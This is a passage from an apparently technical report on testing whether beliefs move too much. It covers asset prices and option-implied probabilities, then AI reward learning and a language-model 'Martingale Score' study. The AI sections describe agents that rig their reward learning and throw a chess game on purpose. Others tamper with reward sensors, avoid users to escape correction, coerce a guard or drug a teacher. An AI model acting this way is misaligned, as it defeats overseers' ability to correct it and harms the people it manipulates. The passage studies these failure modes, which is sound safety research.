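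The bound limits how widely prices range, but not how suddenly they change. The economist Charles Engel shows that a rational price varies at least as much from one period to the next as the hindsight value does. The hindsight value moves smoothly because it already reflects all future events, while a rational price has to jump when news arrives. A bet on a football match is an extreme case, since its hindsight value stays at 1 or 0 throughout, but any sensible belief about the match will move. A price that jumps more than its hindsight value is therefore not a sign of irrationality. Shiller derived a separate limit on price changes from the variability of dividends, and the Standard and Poor's index exceeded that limit about fivefold.

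Some critics objected to Shiller's statistics. *Volatility tests and efficient markets* (Cochrane, 1991) points out that prices and dividends may wander without returning to a fixed trend, in which case the variances in the inequality don't exist. When economists avoid this problem by dividing prices by dividends, the variance bound fails much less often, although closely related tests still reject the theory. Small samples also bias the original tests towards rejection. But *Dividend Innovations and Stock Price Volatility* (1986) derives a bound that holds even for wandering prices, and finds that American share prices exceeded it by a factor of up to twenty. The statistical objections therefore weaken Shiller's original numbers but don't explain away the excess volatility.

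### The joint-hypothesis problem

The more serious objection is that the discount rate may not be constant. If investors demand a higher return for holding shares, as they might in a recession, prices will fall even if nobody expects lower dividends. Shiller accepted that the theory becomes untestable if the rate can vary freely, because some sequence of rates will fit any sequence of prices. But he calculated that to fit his data for the Standard and Poor's index, the real discount rate would have to range from about −4% to 13.5%, which he considered far too much variation.

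Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, agreed that volatility tests are useful for showing that expected returns vary, but argued that they don't help decide whether the variation is rational. In an earlier review with the same main title, Fama (1970) had noted that tests of market efficiency depend partly on the pricing assumption behind them. This is known as the joint-hypothesis problem, because every such test jointly examines the claims that traders use information properly and that the tester has the right formula for turning their beliefs into prices. A failed test shows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one.

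Fama leaned towards rational variation because the same variables predict returns on both shares and bonds, and because expected returns tend to be high when business is bad, when investors might reasonably want more compensation. He conceded that a believer in irrational bubbles could reply that bubbles spread from one market to another and follow the business cycle. Cochrane similarly concluded that neither side would ever have scientific evidence that the other was wrong.

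Investors may also have feared disasters that never happened. Shiller doubted this, because the feared falls in dividends would have had to be many times larger than those of the Depression, but he admitted he couldn't rule it out. Molavi's learner, who rationally allowed for a refuting signal that never arrived, is in the same position as these investors.

Cochrane also argued that volatility tests are equivalent to ordinary tests of whether returns are predictable. In his Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices* (2014), Shiller replied that the two kinds of test may examine the same hypothesis but differ in power. If a fad takes years to fade, prices will be almost unpredictable from one day to the next, and a test on daily returns can easily miss it. Thousands of daily prices don't solve the problem if they all come from the same few decades. An auditor looking for a slow drift in a value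 learner's beliefs would gain little by recording them every minute instead of every day. The auditor would need a longer record or more cases.

### Prices on a betting exchange

Sports betting requires a milder assumption. Most people value an extra pound about equally whoever wins a match, and they don't wait long for the money. The price in pounds of a contract that pays £1 if a team wins should therefore roughly equal the probability of a win.

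Augenblick and Rabin treated prices on Betfair, an exchange where customers bet against each other, as the beliefs of a single "market". After they removed rapid price changes that looked like transaction noise, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal on average.

Such noise can arise when a price bounces between what buyers offer and what sellers ask without anyone changing their mind. Suppose it alternates between 0.50 and 0.51. Each bounce adds only 0.0001 to movement, but a thousand bounces add 0.1, whereas total movement in an evenly matched game should average 0.25. Filtering out rapid changes is reasonable, but it relies on another assumption about how prices reflect beliefs. If bettors do overreact to trivial news, the filter may remove some of the evidence of this.

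Near-equality on average could still result from opposite errors that cancel out within each event. Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in betting and financial markets as in their experiment. Prices moved too much when the outcome was distant and news was usually weak, and too little when signals were stronger.

The *CruxBench* comparison of Polymarket prices found no general drift, but it has a different limitation. If high prices tended to fall and low prices tended to rise by the same amount, later prices would still match earlier ones on average, and only a test like excess movement would detect the problem.

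### What an option price reveals

Stock options are harder to test because the event being priced affects how much people value money. *Excess Movement in Option-Implied Beliefs* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2025) develops a version of the excess-movement test that allows for this. The details below come from the 2023 version of the paper, *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*.

A call option on a share index gives its owner the right to buy the index at a fixed price on a fixed date. An economist can compare options with different fixed prices to work out what it costs today to receive $1 only if the index ends up in a particular range. Suppose this costs 10 cents for a range that is bad for investors and 30 cents for the neighbouring higher range, which is good for them. Given that the index ends in one of these two ranges, the risk-neutral probability of the bad one is 10/(10+30),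 or 25%. This is the probability that someone indifferent to risk would have to assign to the bad range to agree with the prices.

Taking a ratio removes many of the problems with Shiller's test. If a change in interest rates halves both prices, to 5 and 15 cents, the risk-neutral probability is still 5/(5 + 15) = 25%.

The ratio does not remove the effect of risk aversion. Investors are poorer when the market has fallen, so they value a dollar more in the bad range and will pay more for it. Let $\phi$ be the number of times more valuable a dollar is in the bad range than in the good one. If $p$ is the market's actual belief in the bad range and $\tilde p$ is the risk-neutral probability, then

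$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}=\phi\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Augenblick and Lazarus show the effect with the two-coin example from the previous section. Suppose two heads would be bad news for the investor and a dollar would be worth three times as much to her in that case, so $\phi=3$.

| Coins | Probability | Actual belief | Risk-neutral probability | Movement of actual belief | Movement of risk-neutral probability |
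|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 5/16 | 1/8 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 3/4, 0 | 5/16 | 5/8 |
| Tails first | 1/2 | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Average | | | | 3/16 | 5/16 |

The investor's actual belief moves by 3/16 on average, which equals its initial uncertainty. The risk-neutral probability has an initial uncertainty of 1/4 but moves by 5/16 on average, which is 25% too much. This excess is larger than the geopolitical forecasters showed, even though the investor updates perfectly.

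This happens because multiplying the odds by a constant, as in the formula, has the same effect as starting with the wrong prior and then updating correctly. The risk-neutral probability starts at 1/2 for an event that happens a quarter of the time, so it must fall on average.

### The bound that survives

Although risk aversion breaks the equality, it can produce only a limited amount of excess movement. Let $A$ be the average excess movement of the risk-neutral probability when the index ends in the bad range, and $B$ the average when it ends in the good range. Imagine a world in which the bad range occurs as often as the initial risk-neutral probability $\tilde p_0$ implies. There, the ordinary rule would hold:

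$$\tilde p_0A+(1-\tilde p_0)B=0.$$

In the real world, the bad range occurs with probability $p_0$ instead. If $\phi$ is constant, $A$ and $B$ are the same in both worlds, because only the frequencies of the two outcomes differ. Subtracting the equation above from the real average gives

$$p_0A+(1-p_0)B=(\tilde p_0-p_0)(B-A).$$

Movement can't be negative, so $A$ can't be lower than minus the initial uncertainty, $-\tilde p_0(1-\tilde p_0)$. Putting that value into the first equation shows that $B-A$ is at most $\tilde p_0$. Average excess movement is therefore at most

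$$(\tilde p_0-p_0)\,\tilde p_0.$$

For the coins, the limit is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, twice the actual excess of 1/16. Since $p_0$ can't be negative, the excess averages at most $\tilde p_0^2$, however much investors dislike risk. If the risk-neutral probability starts at 0.2, this limit is 0.04.

The limit is loose, since excess movement comes close to it only in the unusual case where almost all news is very slightly bad and a rare piece of good news settles the question. In Augenblick and Lazarus's simulations with more balanced news and a risk-neutral probability that starts below 1/2, risk aversion made excess movement negative.

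The same algebra applies to a learner with a wrong prior. Someone who starts at 1/2, understands the evidence correctly and eventually learns the truth has average excess movement of at most 1/4, even if the proposition is never true, so their normalised statistic is at most 2 on average. The geopolitical forecasters' 1.20 is well within the range that bad priors alone could produce.

### A constant price of risk

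The bound requires $\phi$ to stay constant during the life of an option, usually a few weeks or months. This is a much weaker assumption than Shiller's constant discount rate, since it allows interest rates and the chance of a large fall in the market to change. Many standard models of asset prices satisfy it exactly or approximately. One well-known exception is a model in which people get used to a standard of living, so their attitude to risk depends on their recent consumption.

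The test works only if $\phi$ can't move freely. If the actual belief stays at 0.5, raising $\phi$ from 1 to 1.5 raises the risk-neutral probability from 0.5 to 0.6, so repeated swings in $\phi$ could create unlimited movement without any change in belief. But $\phi$ is a ratio of expectations, and rational expectations can't swing back and forth predictably. Augenblick and Lazarus prove that the bound still holds if $\phi$ varies but has no tendency to rise, provided that $\phi$ and the actual belief don't change at the same moment. In their simulations of more general cases, rational changes in $\phi$ had little effect on movement.

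*Horizon-Dependent Risk Pricing* (Lazarus, 2022) estimates that investors in index options are more averse to risk over short periods than over long ones. If the same is true within the life of a single option, $\phi$ will rise on average as the expiry date approaches. The proof will then no longer apply, and the simulations will be the main support for the test.

### How far option prices exceed the bound

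The most detailed figures come from slides for an earlier version, Augenblick and Lazarus (2022), which cover daily prices of options on the S&P 500 index from 1996 to 2018. Augenblick and Lazarus divided possible returns into ranges five percentage points wide and tracked the risk-neutral probability of each range relative to the next. They also estimated the noise in the prices from minute-by-minute quotes on 30 random trading days and subtracted twice the noise variance from excess movement.

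They then calculated the smallest $\phi$ that could account for the price movement, rather than choosing a value and checking whether prices violated the bound. Across all but the most extreme ranges, this minimum was 54.7, meaning that investors would have to value a dollar about 55 times more if the market returned, say, −2% than if it returned 3%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 9.8 and has no upper limit.

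Economists usually express such preferences as relative risk aversion, which here is approximately $(\phi-1)/0.05$. A $\phi$ of 1.5 implies a risk aversion of 10, which is high for most economic models. The estimate of 54.7 implies 1,075, and even the lower end of the confidence interval implies about 175.

In the 2023 version, Augenblick and Lazarus report that in many cases no value of $\phi$ satisfies a stricter form of the bound, which uses additional information about how news arrives. In the 2025 version, they again find that prices "routinely" violate the bounds.

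This is still a joint test, so either beliefs or the price of risk must be moving too much. To separate the two, Augenblick and Lazarus looked at what accompanied excess movement, and found a strong relationship with signs of overreaction but detected none with measures of how much the price of risk varied. The second result is weak evidence by itself because the price of risk is hard to measure. The slides add a more direct comparison with probabilities that professional economic forecasters state in a survey. Excess movement in option prices rose and fell with excess movement in those forecasts. Risk aversion doesn't distort survey answers the way it distorts prices, so this correlation favours overreaction, but it doesn't show how much of the excess movement overreaction explains.

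### Turning a learner's scores into beliefs

Developers often train AI systems with a reward model, a program that scores possible answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Like a price, a score can be converted into a probability only by assuming a formula. A common formula treats the difference between two scores as the logarithm of the odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other. The resulting probability is a prediction about one choice, and turning it into a belief about which reward function is correct requires another assumption.

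A mistake in the formula can make a sound learner look faulty. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts at 1/2 and receives signals that are each right three quarters of the time, but the auditor's formula doubles the logarithm of its odds. When the learner's belief is 3/4, the auditor reads its odds of 3 to 1 as 9 to 1, a belief of 9/10. After the next signal, the auditor will see either 81/82 or 1/2, which average about 0.80. Because this is below 9/10, the learner seems to have been overconfident and to be moving back towards 1/2. Over the two signals, its apparent movement is 51% greater than its apparent uncertainty reduction.

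A learner that overreacts with $\beta=2$ and reports its beliefs accurately would produce exactly the same numbers, so no test of the belief stream alone can distinguish the two.

The drift test is less affected by this mistake, because doubling the logarithm of the odds exaggerates both answers equally. But it can give misleading results when the formula favours one answer. If the household robot's scores understate "quick dinners" by a fixed amount, its apparent belief will start too low and rise on average as evidence arrives. An auditor could easily mistake that rise for steering.

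For a fixed error of this kind, an auditor can follow Augenblick and Lazarus in calculating how large the error would have to be to explain the result. Their bound doesn't cover an error of scale, which changes the apparent strength of every signal. To check the scale, the auditor needs evidence from outside the belief stream, such as real choices that show how often people prefer an answer when the formula gives it a 90% chance.

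## A child who chooses which parent to ask

A value learner can sometimes change what it will conclude, whereas the geopolitical forecasters and the baseball algorithm could not change the events they were predicting. Armstrong and colleagues analyse this problem with the example of a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. She asks one parent and adopts that parent's answer. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so she will score 10 if she ends up with the banker's reward function and only 1 with the doctor's.

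The child always follows the same rule, but whether she is learning anything depends on how her parents' answers are related.

### From histories to reward functions

In the paper's model, an agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this a fixed number of times. The full sequence of actions and observations is a complete history, $h$. An environment, $\mu$, determines how likely each observation is after each action, and the agent has a prior, $\xi$, over which environment it is in. A reward function, $R$, gives every complete history a score.

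A reward-function learning process, $\rho$, is a rule that assigns a probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ to each reward function after each complete history. The child asks one of two parents and hears one of two answers, so there are four possible histories. Her rule assigns probability 1 to the banker's reward function if the parent she asks says "banker", and to the doctor's if that parent says "doctor".

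This definition is very broad. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, gives the example of an agent whose goal depends on whether a coin shows heads or tails. An agent that can only look at the coin discovers its goal, while one that can also turn the coin over chooses its goal, even though the same rule connects the coin to the goal.

The paper defines two properties that rule out this kind of choice. The weaker one is unriggability. The expected conclusion, which must not depend on the policy $\pi$, is

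$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h),\qquad\text{where}\quad e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R.$$

Here $e_\rho(h)$ is the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history $h$. If the child gave the two careers equal probability, $e_\rho(h)$ would be half the banker's score plus half the doctor's. The first sum averages over all the histories the policy might produce. The same condition must hold from every later point in the history, so an agent can't start rigging halfway through.

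A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines which reward function is correct, or at least how probable each one is. Formally, there must be a fixed assignment $\eta$ of reward functions to environments such that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about a fact, but can't change the fact. Every such process is also unriggable, because a Bayesian's expected future belief about a fixed fact equals its current belief, however the evidence is gathered.

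### Three kinds of family

Armstrong and colleagues apply the child's rule to three different priors.

| What the child believes about her parents | Chance of "banker" from her mother | Chance of "banker" from her father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree, and both answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent, and both are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
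| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

If the parents always agree, the child can learn their shared opinion by asking either one. But if she already knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she chooses her career by choosing whom to ask. The earlier post *Rigged reward learning* describes a cruder version, in which a domestic robot can set a switch to tidying or cooking and chooses cooking because it yields more reward.

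When the parents' answers are independent, the child can't push her expected conclusion towards banking by choosing whom to ask, since both parents are equally likely to recommend it. But no fixed fact about the family can explain what she concludes. Suppose her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor". If she asks her mother, she can't tell this family from one in which both parents favour banking, and she becomes certain that banking is right. If a fixed fact explained her certainty, banking would have to be right in both families. But if she asked her father, she would become certain that medicine is right, and by the same reasoning medicine would have to be right in this family too. Both can't be true, so her career depends on which parent she asks in the half of families where the parents disagree. This makes the process influenceable.

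An auditor who knows only the rule "do what the parent says" therefore can't tell whether a process is riggable. That also depends on the learner's prior, which may be wrong. A child who believes her parents' answers are independent, when in fact her mother always says "banker", has an unriggable process by the paper's definition. She has no reason to prefer asking her mother, but if she asks her, she will always conclude "banker".

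### Where the martingale comes from

If a process is unriggable, the expected conclusion from a partial history $h_m$ is the same whatever the agent does next, so we can write it as $e_\rho(h_m)$ without specifying a policy. For a riggable process, this notation would be ambiguous because the expectation depends on the agent's policy.

Now let the agent take any action $a$ and receive an observation $o$. The average of the new expected conclusions, weighted by how likely each observation is, must be the expected conclusion of a policy that begins with $a$. Since every policy has the same expected conclusion,

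$$\sum_o P(o\mid h_m a,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_m a o)=e_\rho(h_m).$$

This is the martingale property, and it holds for every action the agent could take, including those it would never choose. Conversely, if the equation holds for every action at every point, applying it repeatedly from the end of the history back to the start shows that all policies have the same expected conclusion.

The equation constrains the average reward function, which can stay constant while the probabilities of individual reward functions change. Suppose there is a third career that always pays halfway between banking and medicine. One action makes the child certain that the third career is right, and another makes her certain of either banking or medicine, with equal probability. Both actions lead to the same average reward function, so the process can be unriggable even though the child can choose whether the third career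 ends up with a probability of 0 or 1. An auditor who tracked each probability separately would notice this influence, but it doesn't count as rigging under the paper's definition.

### An agent that plays to lose

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an agent can manipulate an unriggable process. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and its reward function should give a reward of 1 if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two possible reward functions but not the sides. If it does so and the coin assigns it white, it will be rewarded only if black wins.

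Whether or not the agent makes the swap, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward function that favours white, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent should make the swap and throw the game.

The agent's belief about its reward function goes from 1/2 to 0 or 1 equally often with or without the swap, so no test of the sequence of beliefs alone could detect the manipulation. An auditor would also need to record the coin tosses and know which reward function each result was supposed to produce.

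### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected conclusion after every history. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, because a policy's value depends only on those expected conclusions. The proof may require adding environments to the ones the agent originally considered possible.

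For the child whose parents answer independently, the four original families are enough. Let $R_B$ and $R_D$ be the banker's and doctor's reward functions. The construction gives each family its own "correct" reward function:

| Family | "Correct" reward function |
|---|---|
| Both parents say "banker" | $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ |
| The parents disagree | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ |
| Both parents say "doctor" | $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ |

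If the child's mother says "banker", her father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The average of the first two reward functions in the table is $R_B$, as her original rule requires. She can now be described as learning a fixed fact about her family, but the fact is strange, because in a family that favours banking, the correct reward function penalises success as a doctor.

In another version, both parents write down their answers before the child chooses whom to ask, and she sees both answers afterwards. She then knows which family she is in, so averaging over families no longer helps. Armstrong and colleagues have to add 12 impossible environments, in which her choice changes what her parents have already written. Each of the resulting 16 environments has a probability of 1/16, and the impossible effects cancel out, so the child's predictions about what she will see do not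 change.

In the chess example, the construction similarly requires worlds where the swap changes how the coin lands. The resulting process is formally uninfluenceable, yet the agent would still make the swap and lose on purpose. Being uninfluenceable therefore offers real protection only if the agent's environments, and the facts it is supposed to learn in them, are realistic.

### Giving up reward for certain

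A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", and that asking her mother loses her one point whichever career she ends up in. She scores 9 if she asks her mother and becomes a banker, and 1 if she asks her father and becomes a doctor. She therefore maximises her score by asking her mother, even though, for any given career, both reward functions would give her one point more for asking her father.

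Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that for every riggable process, some replacement of its reward functions makes the optimal agent do it. The replacement must preserve weighted averages, so an equal mixture of two reward functions becomes an equal mixture of their replacements.

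The proof generalises the example of the child. If a process is riggable, there must be a point at which two actions lead to different expected conclusions. The proof then substitutes reward functions that all give the first action one point less than the second. But the first action leads to a conclusion under which the agent scores 1, while the second leads to one under which it scores 0. The agent therefore takes the first action, even though every reward function scores the second higher.

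The theorem doesn't mean that every riggable learner will behave this way with its actual reward functions. If banking and medicine earned her the same reward, the child would have no reason to give up a point to ask her mother, but her learning process would still be riggable.

### Asking what would have happened

The paper proposes a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If it was written an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the agent is told to maximise whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write something convenient itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggest telling the agent to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information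 about what would otherwise have been there.

More generally, the designer chooses a default policy, $\pi$, and defines the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following it:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho).$$

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does. If the default is to ask the mother, the correct career is the one she would have recommended. The child may still ask her father, but his answer matters only if it helps her predict her mother's.

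Armstrong and colleagues tested this remedy in a gridworld, a simulated world in which an agent moves between squares. The agent can collect money, worth 10 under the banker's reward function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor's. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is one square from the start and the mother is two squares away in the other direction. If the agent asks neither parent, it gives each reward function a probability of 1/2.

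The researchers compared a standard agent, which adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, with a counterfactual agent, whose default is to go to the mother. Both learned through Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, and each setup was run 1,000 times. In the table, the nominal reward is what the standard agent earns by its own learning rule, and the true reward is what it earns if the mother's answer is correct.

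| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Nominal reward | True reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", known in advance | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", known in advance | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
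| Always the same | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent could also predict her answer, but its rule gives the banker's reward function a probability of 1 only after she answers, so it makes four extra moves to ask a pointless question.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. While it remains undecided, its learning rule gives it half the banker's reward for collecting the money, which is far more than it could earn with the stethoscope. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a similar case, in which an AI must find out whether people want cake or death. The AI will accept a guard's answer once it is 99% sure that the guard tells the truth. If it is 98% sure and expects the guard to say "cake", but death is easier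 to provide, it does best to stop investigating. It could also use the delay to take control of the guard and force the opposite answer.

When the answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. He disagrees with the mother half the time, and the agent then collects something worthless and scores −0.3. The other half of the time it averages 5.2, so its overall average is 2.45.

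All these rewards follow from simple arithmetic, so the experiment mainly confirms that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the flawed policies. It doesn't show how often real systems would do so. The 2.45 figure also depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as the authority. If the default had been to ask the father, the standard agent would have done the right thing. The remedy prevents the agent from choosing the authority, but the designer still has to choose the right one.

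Only the pointless question would make the agent's average belief drift. It leads to a loss of 0.4, compared with 1.0 for refusing to ask and 2.55 for asking the wrong parent.

### Tampering with feedback

An earlier proposal, Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses the martingale condition to restrict what an agent may do. The agent treats its reward signal as evidence about what people value. A chess program, for example, might use its rewards to learn which positions count as wins. But it could also alter its sensor to always report the maximum reward, and then conclude that whatever position it is in must be a win.

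Everitt and Hutter give the agent two sets of beliefs. One, $B(r\mid s)$, is the probability that the sensor will show reward $r$ in state $s$. The other, $C(r\mid s)$, is the probability that people would assign reward $r$ to that state. If the agent has altered its sensor, it will be almost certain of a high reading but still unsure whether the state deserves one, so the two probabilities will differ. They allow only actions after which $B$ and $C$ agree in every state that might result.

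When $B$ and $C$ agree, the probability that weights each possible reading equals the one the agent divides by in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. The expected posterior of every utility function (a candidate description of what people value) therefore equals its prior. The agent can still learn from a reward, but it can't expect an action to favour one utility function over another. In the paper's illustration, seeing milk in the fridge should change your belief about whether there is milk in it, but deciding to look shouldn't.

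Everitt and Hutter also prove that an agent restricted in this way chooses actions by how good it expects the resulting state to be, given its current beliefs about people's values. The reward signal does not affect this calculation, so the agent gains nothing by altering its sensor. However, their analysis covers only one action followed by one reward, and they leave open how to build an agent whose two sets of beliefs reliably agree when there is no tampering.

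*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines longer interactions and describes feedback tampering, in which an agent influences how people train or update its reward function. In the paper's gridworld, an agent is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its program mistakenly rewards it for rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on squares that change whether rocks and diamonds earn or lose points. An optimal standard agent makes both earn points and collects everything.

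Everitt and colleagues use different terms from Armstrong and colleagues. They call a process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is how this report defines unriggable.

They discuss two ways to build such a process. In the first, the agent treats the user's intended reward function as a hidden fact and learns about it by Bayes' rule, as in the case of the parents who always agree. But the designer must specify how the user's feedback relates to that fact, because the agent never observes the fact and so can't learn the relationship from data. If the designer assumes that users act more or less rationally, for example, the agent will misread feedback that it has corrupted.

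The counterfactual remedy avoids this problem if the agent can learn how users normally give feedback and predict what they would have said under the default policy. However, the agent may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under that policy. With either approach, the agent may also have such a strong incentive to gain information that it interrogates the user by force.

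### Learners that people can correct

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Designers who want an unriggable process would therefore have to settle many details in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This is a serious limitation, since developers usually want to be able to correct a system after deployment. They suggest looking for "almost unriggable" compromises that are easier to specify and change.

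*REALab* (2020), which presents a framework for studying tampering, is more pessimistic. It argues that an agent's actions may influence any form of feedback, and that this will become normal as people use agents for important tasks.

Another option, proposed by Everitt and colleagues, is to remove the agent's motive to interfere with corrections. At each step, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function and ignores the possibility that a later change will alter its behaviour. In the gridworld, an optimal agent of this kind neither avoids the user nor steps on the special squares, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. An agent that takes future changes into account avoids the user so it can keep collecting rocks.

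This solution assumes that the agent's reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. Under those assumptions, the learning process can remain riggable without giving the agent a reason to rig it. An auditor who shows that a process is riggable would still need evidence that the agent benefits from rigging it.

### Disputes over the definitions

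Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* that the paper's mathematical approach is probably a dead end. Suppose an agent is certain from the start that its goal is to make its human teacher smile. Nothing it does can change that belief, so its learning process is unriggable and, by the paper's definition, also uninfluenceable. But the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

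Holtman's example is consistent with the theorems, which concern how an agent acquires its reward function, not whether that function is a good one. But it shows that "uninfluenceable" is a misleading name if readers take it to mean that the agent has no reason to manipulate people. Holtman suggests representing the teacher's mental state separately from the rest of the environment, so that designers can rule out incentives to alter it. He also warns that if an agent can influence its reward function, a prior under which it cannot may involve strange assumptions about the world. The impossible environments in Armstrong and colleagues' proof are an extreme example.

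Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether a well-designed learner would rig its learning. His comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* concern assistance games, in which a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows at first. The true reward function is fixed, so an AI that plays optimally must update its beliefs about that function as a Bayesian would, and can't expect to push those beliefs in a chosen direction. Shah argued that rigging arises when designers separate the part that acts from the part that estimates preferences, and the acting part has information that the estimating part lacks.

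Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. He agreed that there would be no rigging if the AI's beliefs concerned facts beyond its influence. But a process can look Bayesian without meeting that condition. An AI might start with equal probabilities for "cake" and "death" and update on whatever its programmer says. The process is riggable if the AI can influence what the programmer says.

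Armstrong also argued that proper Bayesian updating can still lead to behaviour that looks like manipulation. Suppose people refuse heroin if asked before trying it but request more afterwards. An AI that assumes people know and express their true preferences might conclude that heroin is good for anyone who receives it before being asked. It would then have a reason to give people heroin without asking. The AI's choice of actions would be consistent with its estimate of preferences, and neither process would be manipulating the other.

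Shah accepted that this was a serious problem and that assistance games don't solve it, but he didn't consider it rigging. In his view, the AI is reasoning correctly from bad assumptions about people. It could therefore do something its users would find horrifying while its expected belief, as calculated from those assumptions, stayed constant.

Shah's argument also requires the person's true reward function to stay fixed while the AI learns about it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption and study systems that can change what people want.

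## Language models reasoning about contested questions

Armstrong and colleagues could state exactly what their imaginary child believed because they had invented her. Researchers who test a language model have to infer its beliefs from the text it writes, the probabilities it gives to possible next words, or the activity inside its network, and they have tried all three.

*Martingale Score* is the study that comes closest to human values. In it, Zhonghao He, Tianyi Qiu, Hirokazu Shirado and Maarten Sap tested whether a model's initial belief about a question predicts how reasoning will change that belief.

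A model receives no outside evidence while it reasons. An ideal Bayesian in that position would not change her belief, because she already sees every consequence of her evidence. The martingale rule is still a sensible standard for a limited reasoner, who shouldn't be able to predict which way further thought will move her belief on average.

### From a chain of reasoning to a slope

The researchers ask a model to think about a question step by step. A separate model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) then acts as a judge. It reads the steps and gives a probability that the answer is "yes" at the start and after each step. If $b$ is the belief before a step and $\Delta b$ is the change that follows, a regression fits a straight line to the changes:

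$$\Delta b=\beta_0+\beta_1 b+\varepsilon.$$

$\varepsilon$ is the part of each change that the line does not explain. The Martingale Score is the slope, $\beta_1$. With a slope of 0.1, a belief of 0.8 will change, on average, by 0.05 more than a belief of 0.3. Beliefs spread apart when the slope is positive, which the researchers call entrenchment, and draw together when it is negative. For a Bayesian with a correct model of the evidence, the slope should be zero, because the prior belief is an instrument.

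The effect of even a small slope compounds. A slope of 0.1 widens the gap between two beliefs by 10% at each step, so beliefs that start at 0.4 and 0.6 would be about 0.32 apart, on average, after five steps.

If beliefs don't drift overall, average excess movement per step equals −2 times the Martingale Score times the variance of the earlier beliefs. A positive score therefore corresponds to too little movement. In Augenblick and Rabin's models, confirmation bias and underreaction both have this effect, but the beliefs of the geopolitical forecasters they studied moved too much.

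The researchers use a judge, GPT-4o, because language models' own confidence ratings are often unreliable. But their prompt asks the judge for its own probability, as an "independent third-party observer" of the reasoning, so the resulting belief stream measures how far a model's argument persuades GPT-4o. This may differ from what the model itself would say or act on.

To check the judge, GPT-4o, the researchers compared its probabilities with those of three other models and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.78. Two people also rated about 20 problems each, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.88 and 0.72. The judge's probabilities are clearly not arbitrary, but these comparisons can't rule out an error that all the judges share. For example, the judge receives the whole chain of reasoning before it fills in the probabilities from the beginning, so a later step could influence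 an earlier probability.

Even a small leak of this kind would matter. Suppose beliefs start at 0.3 or 0.7, and reasoning moves each one up or down by 0.2 with equal probability, so the true slope is zero. If the judge's first number already includes a tenth of the coming change, the measured slope will be about 0.09. (Random errors in the judge's numbers push the slope the other way, as the next section explains.)

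### Forecasts, values and paper reviews

The forecasting questions came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket and concerned events after the models' training data ended. The value-laden questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. For paper review, each model acted as a conference official who must accept or reject a paper after reading its abstract, the reviews and the replies to them.

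The researchers had models reason step by step, and also had two copies of a model debate opposite sides of a question. The table gives the scores per step when the models received no special instructions, and its last row is the average across the six models.

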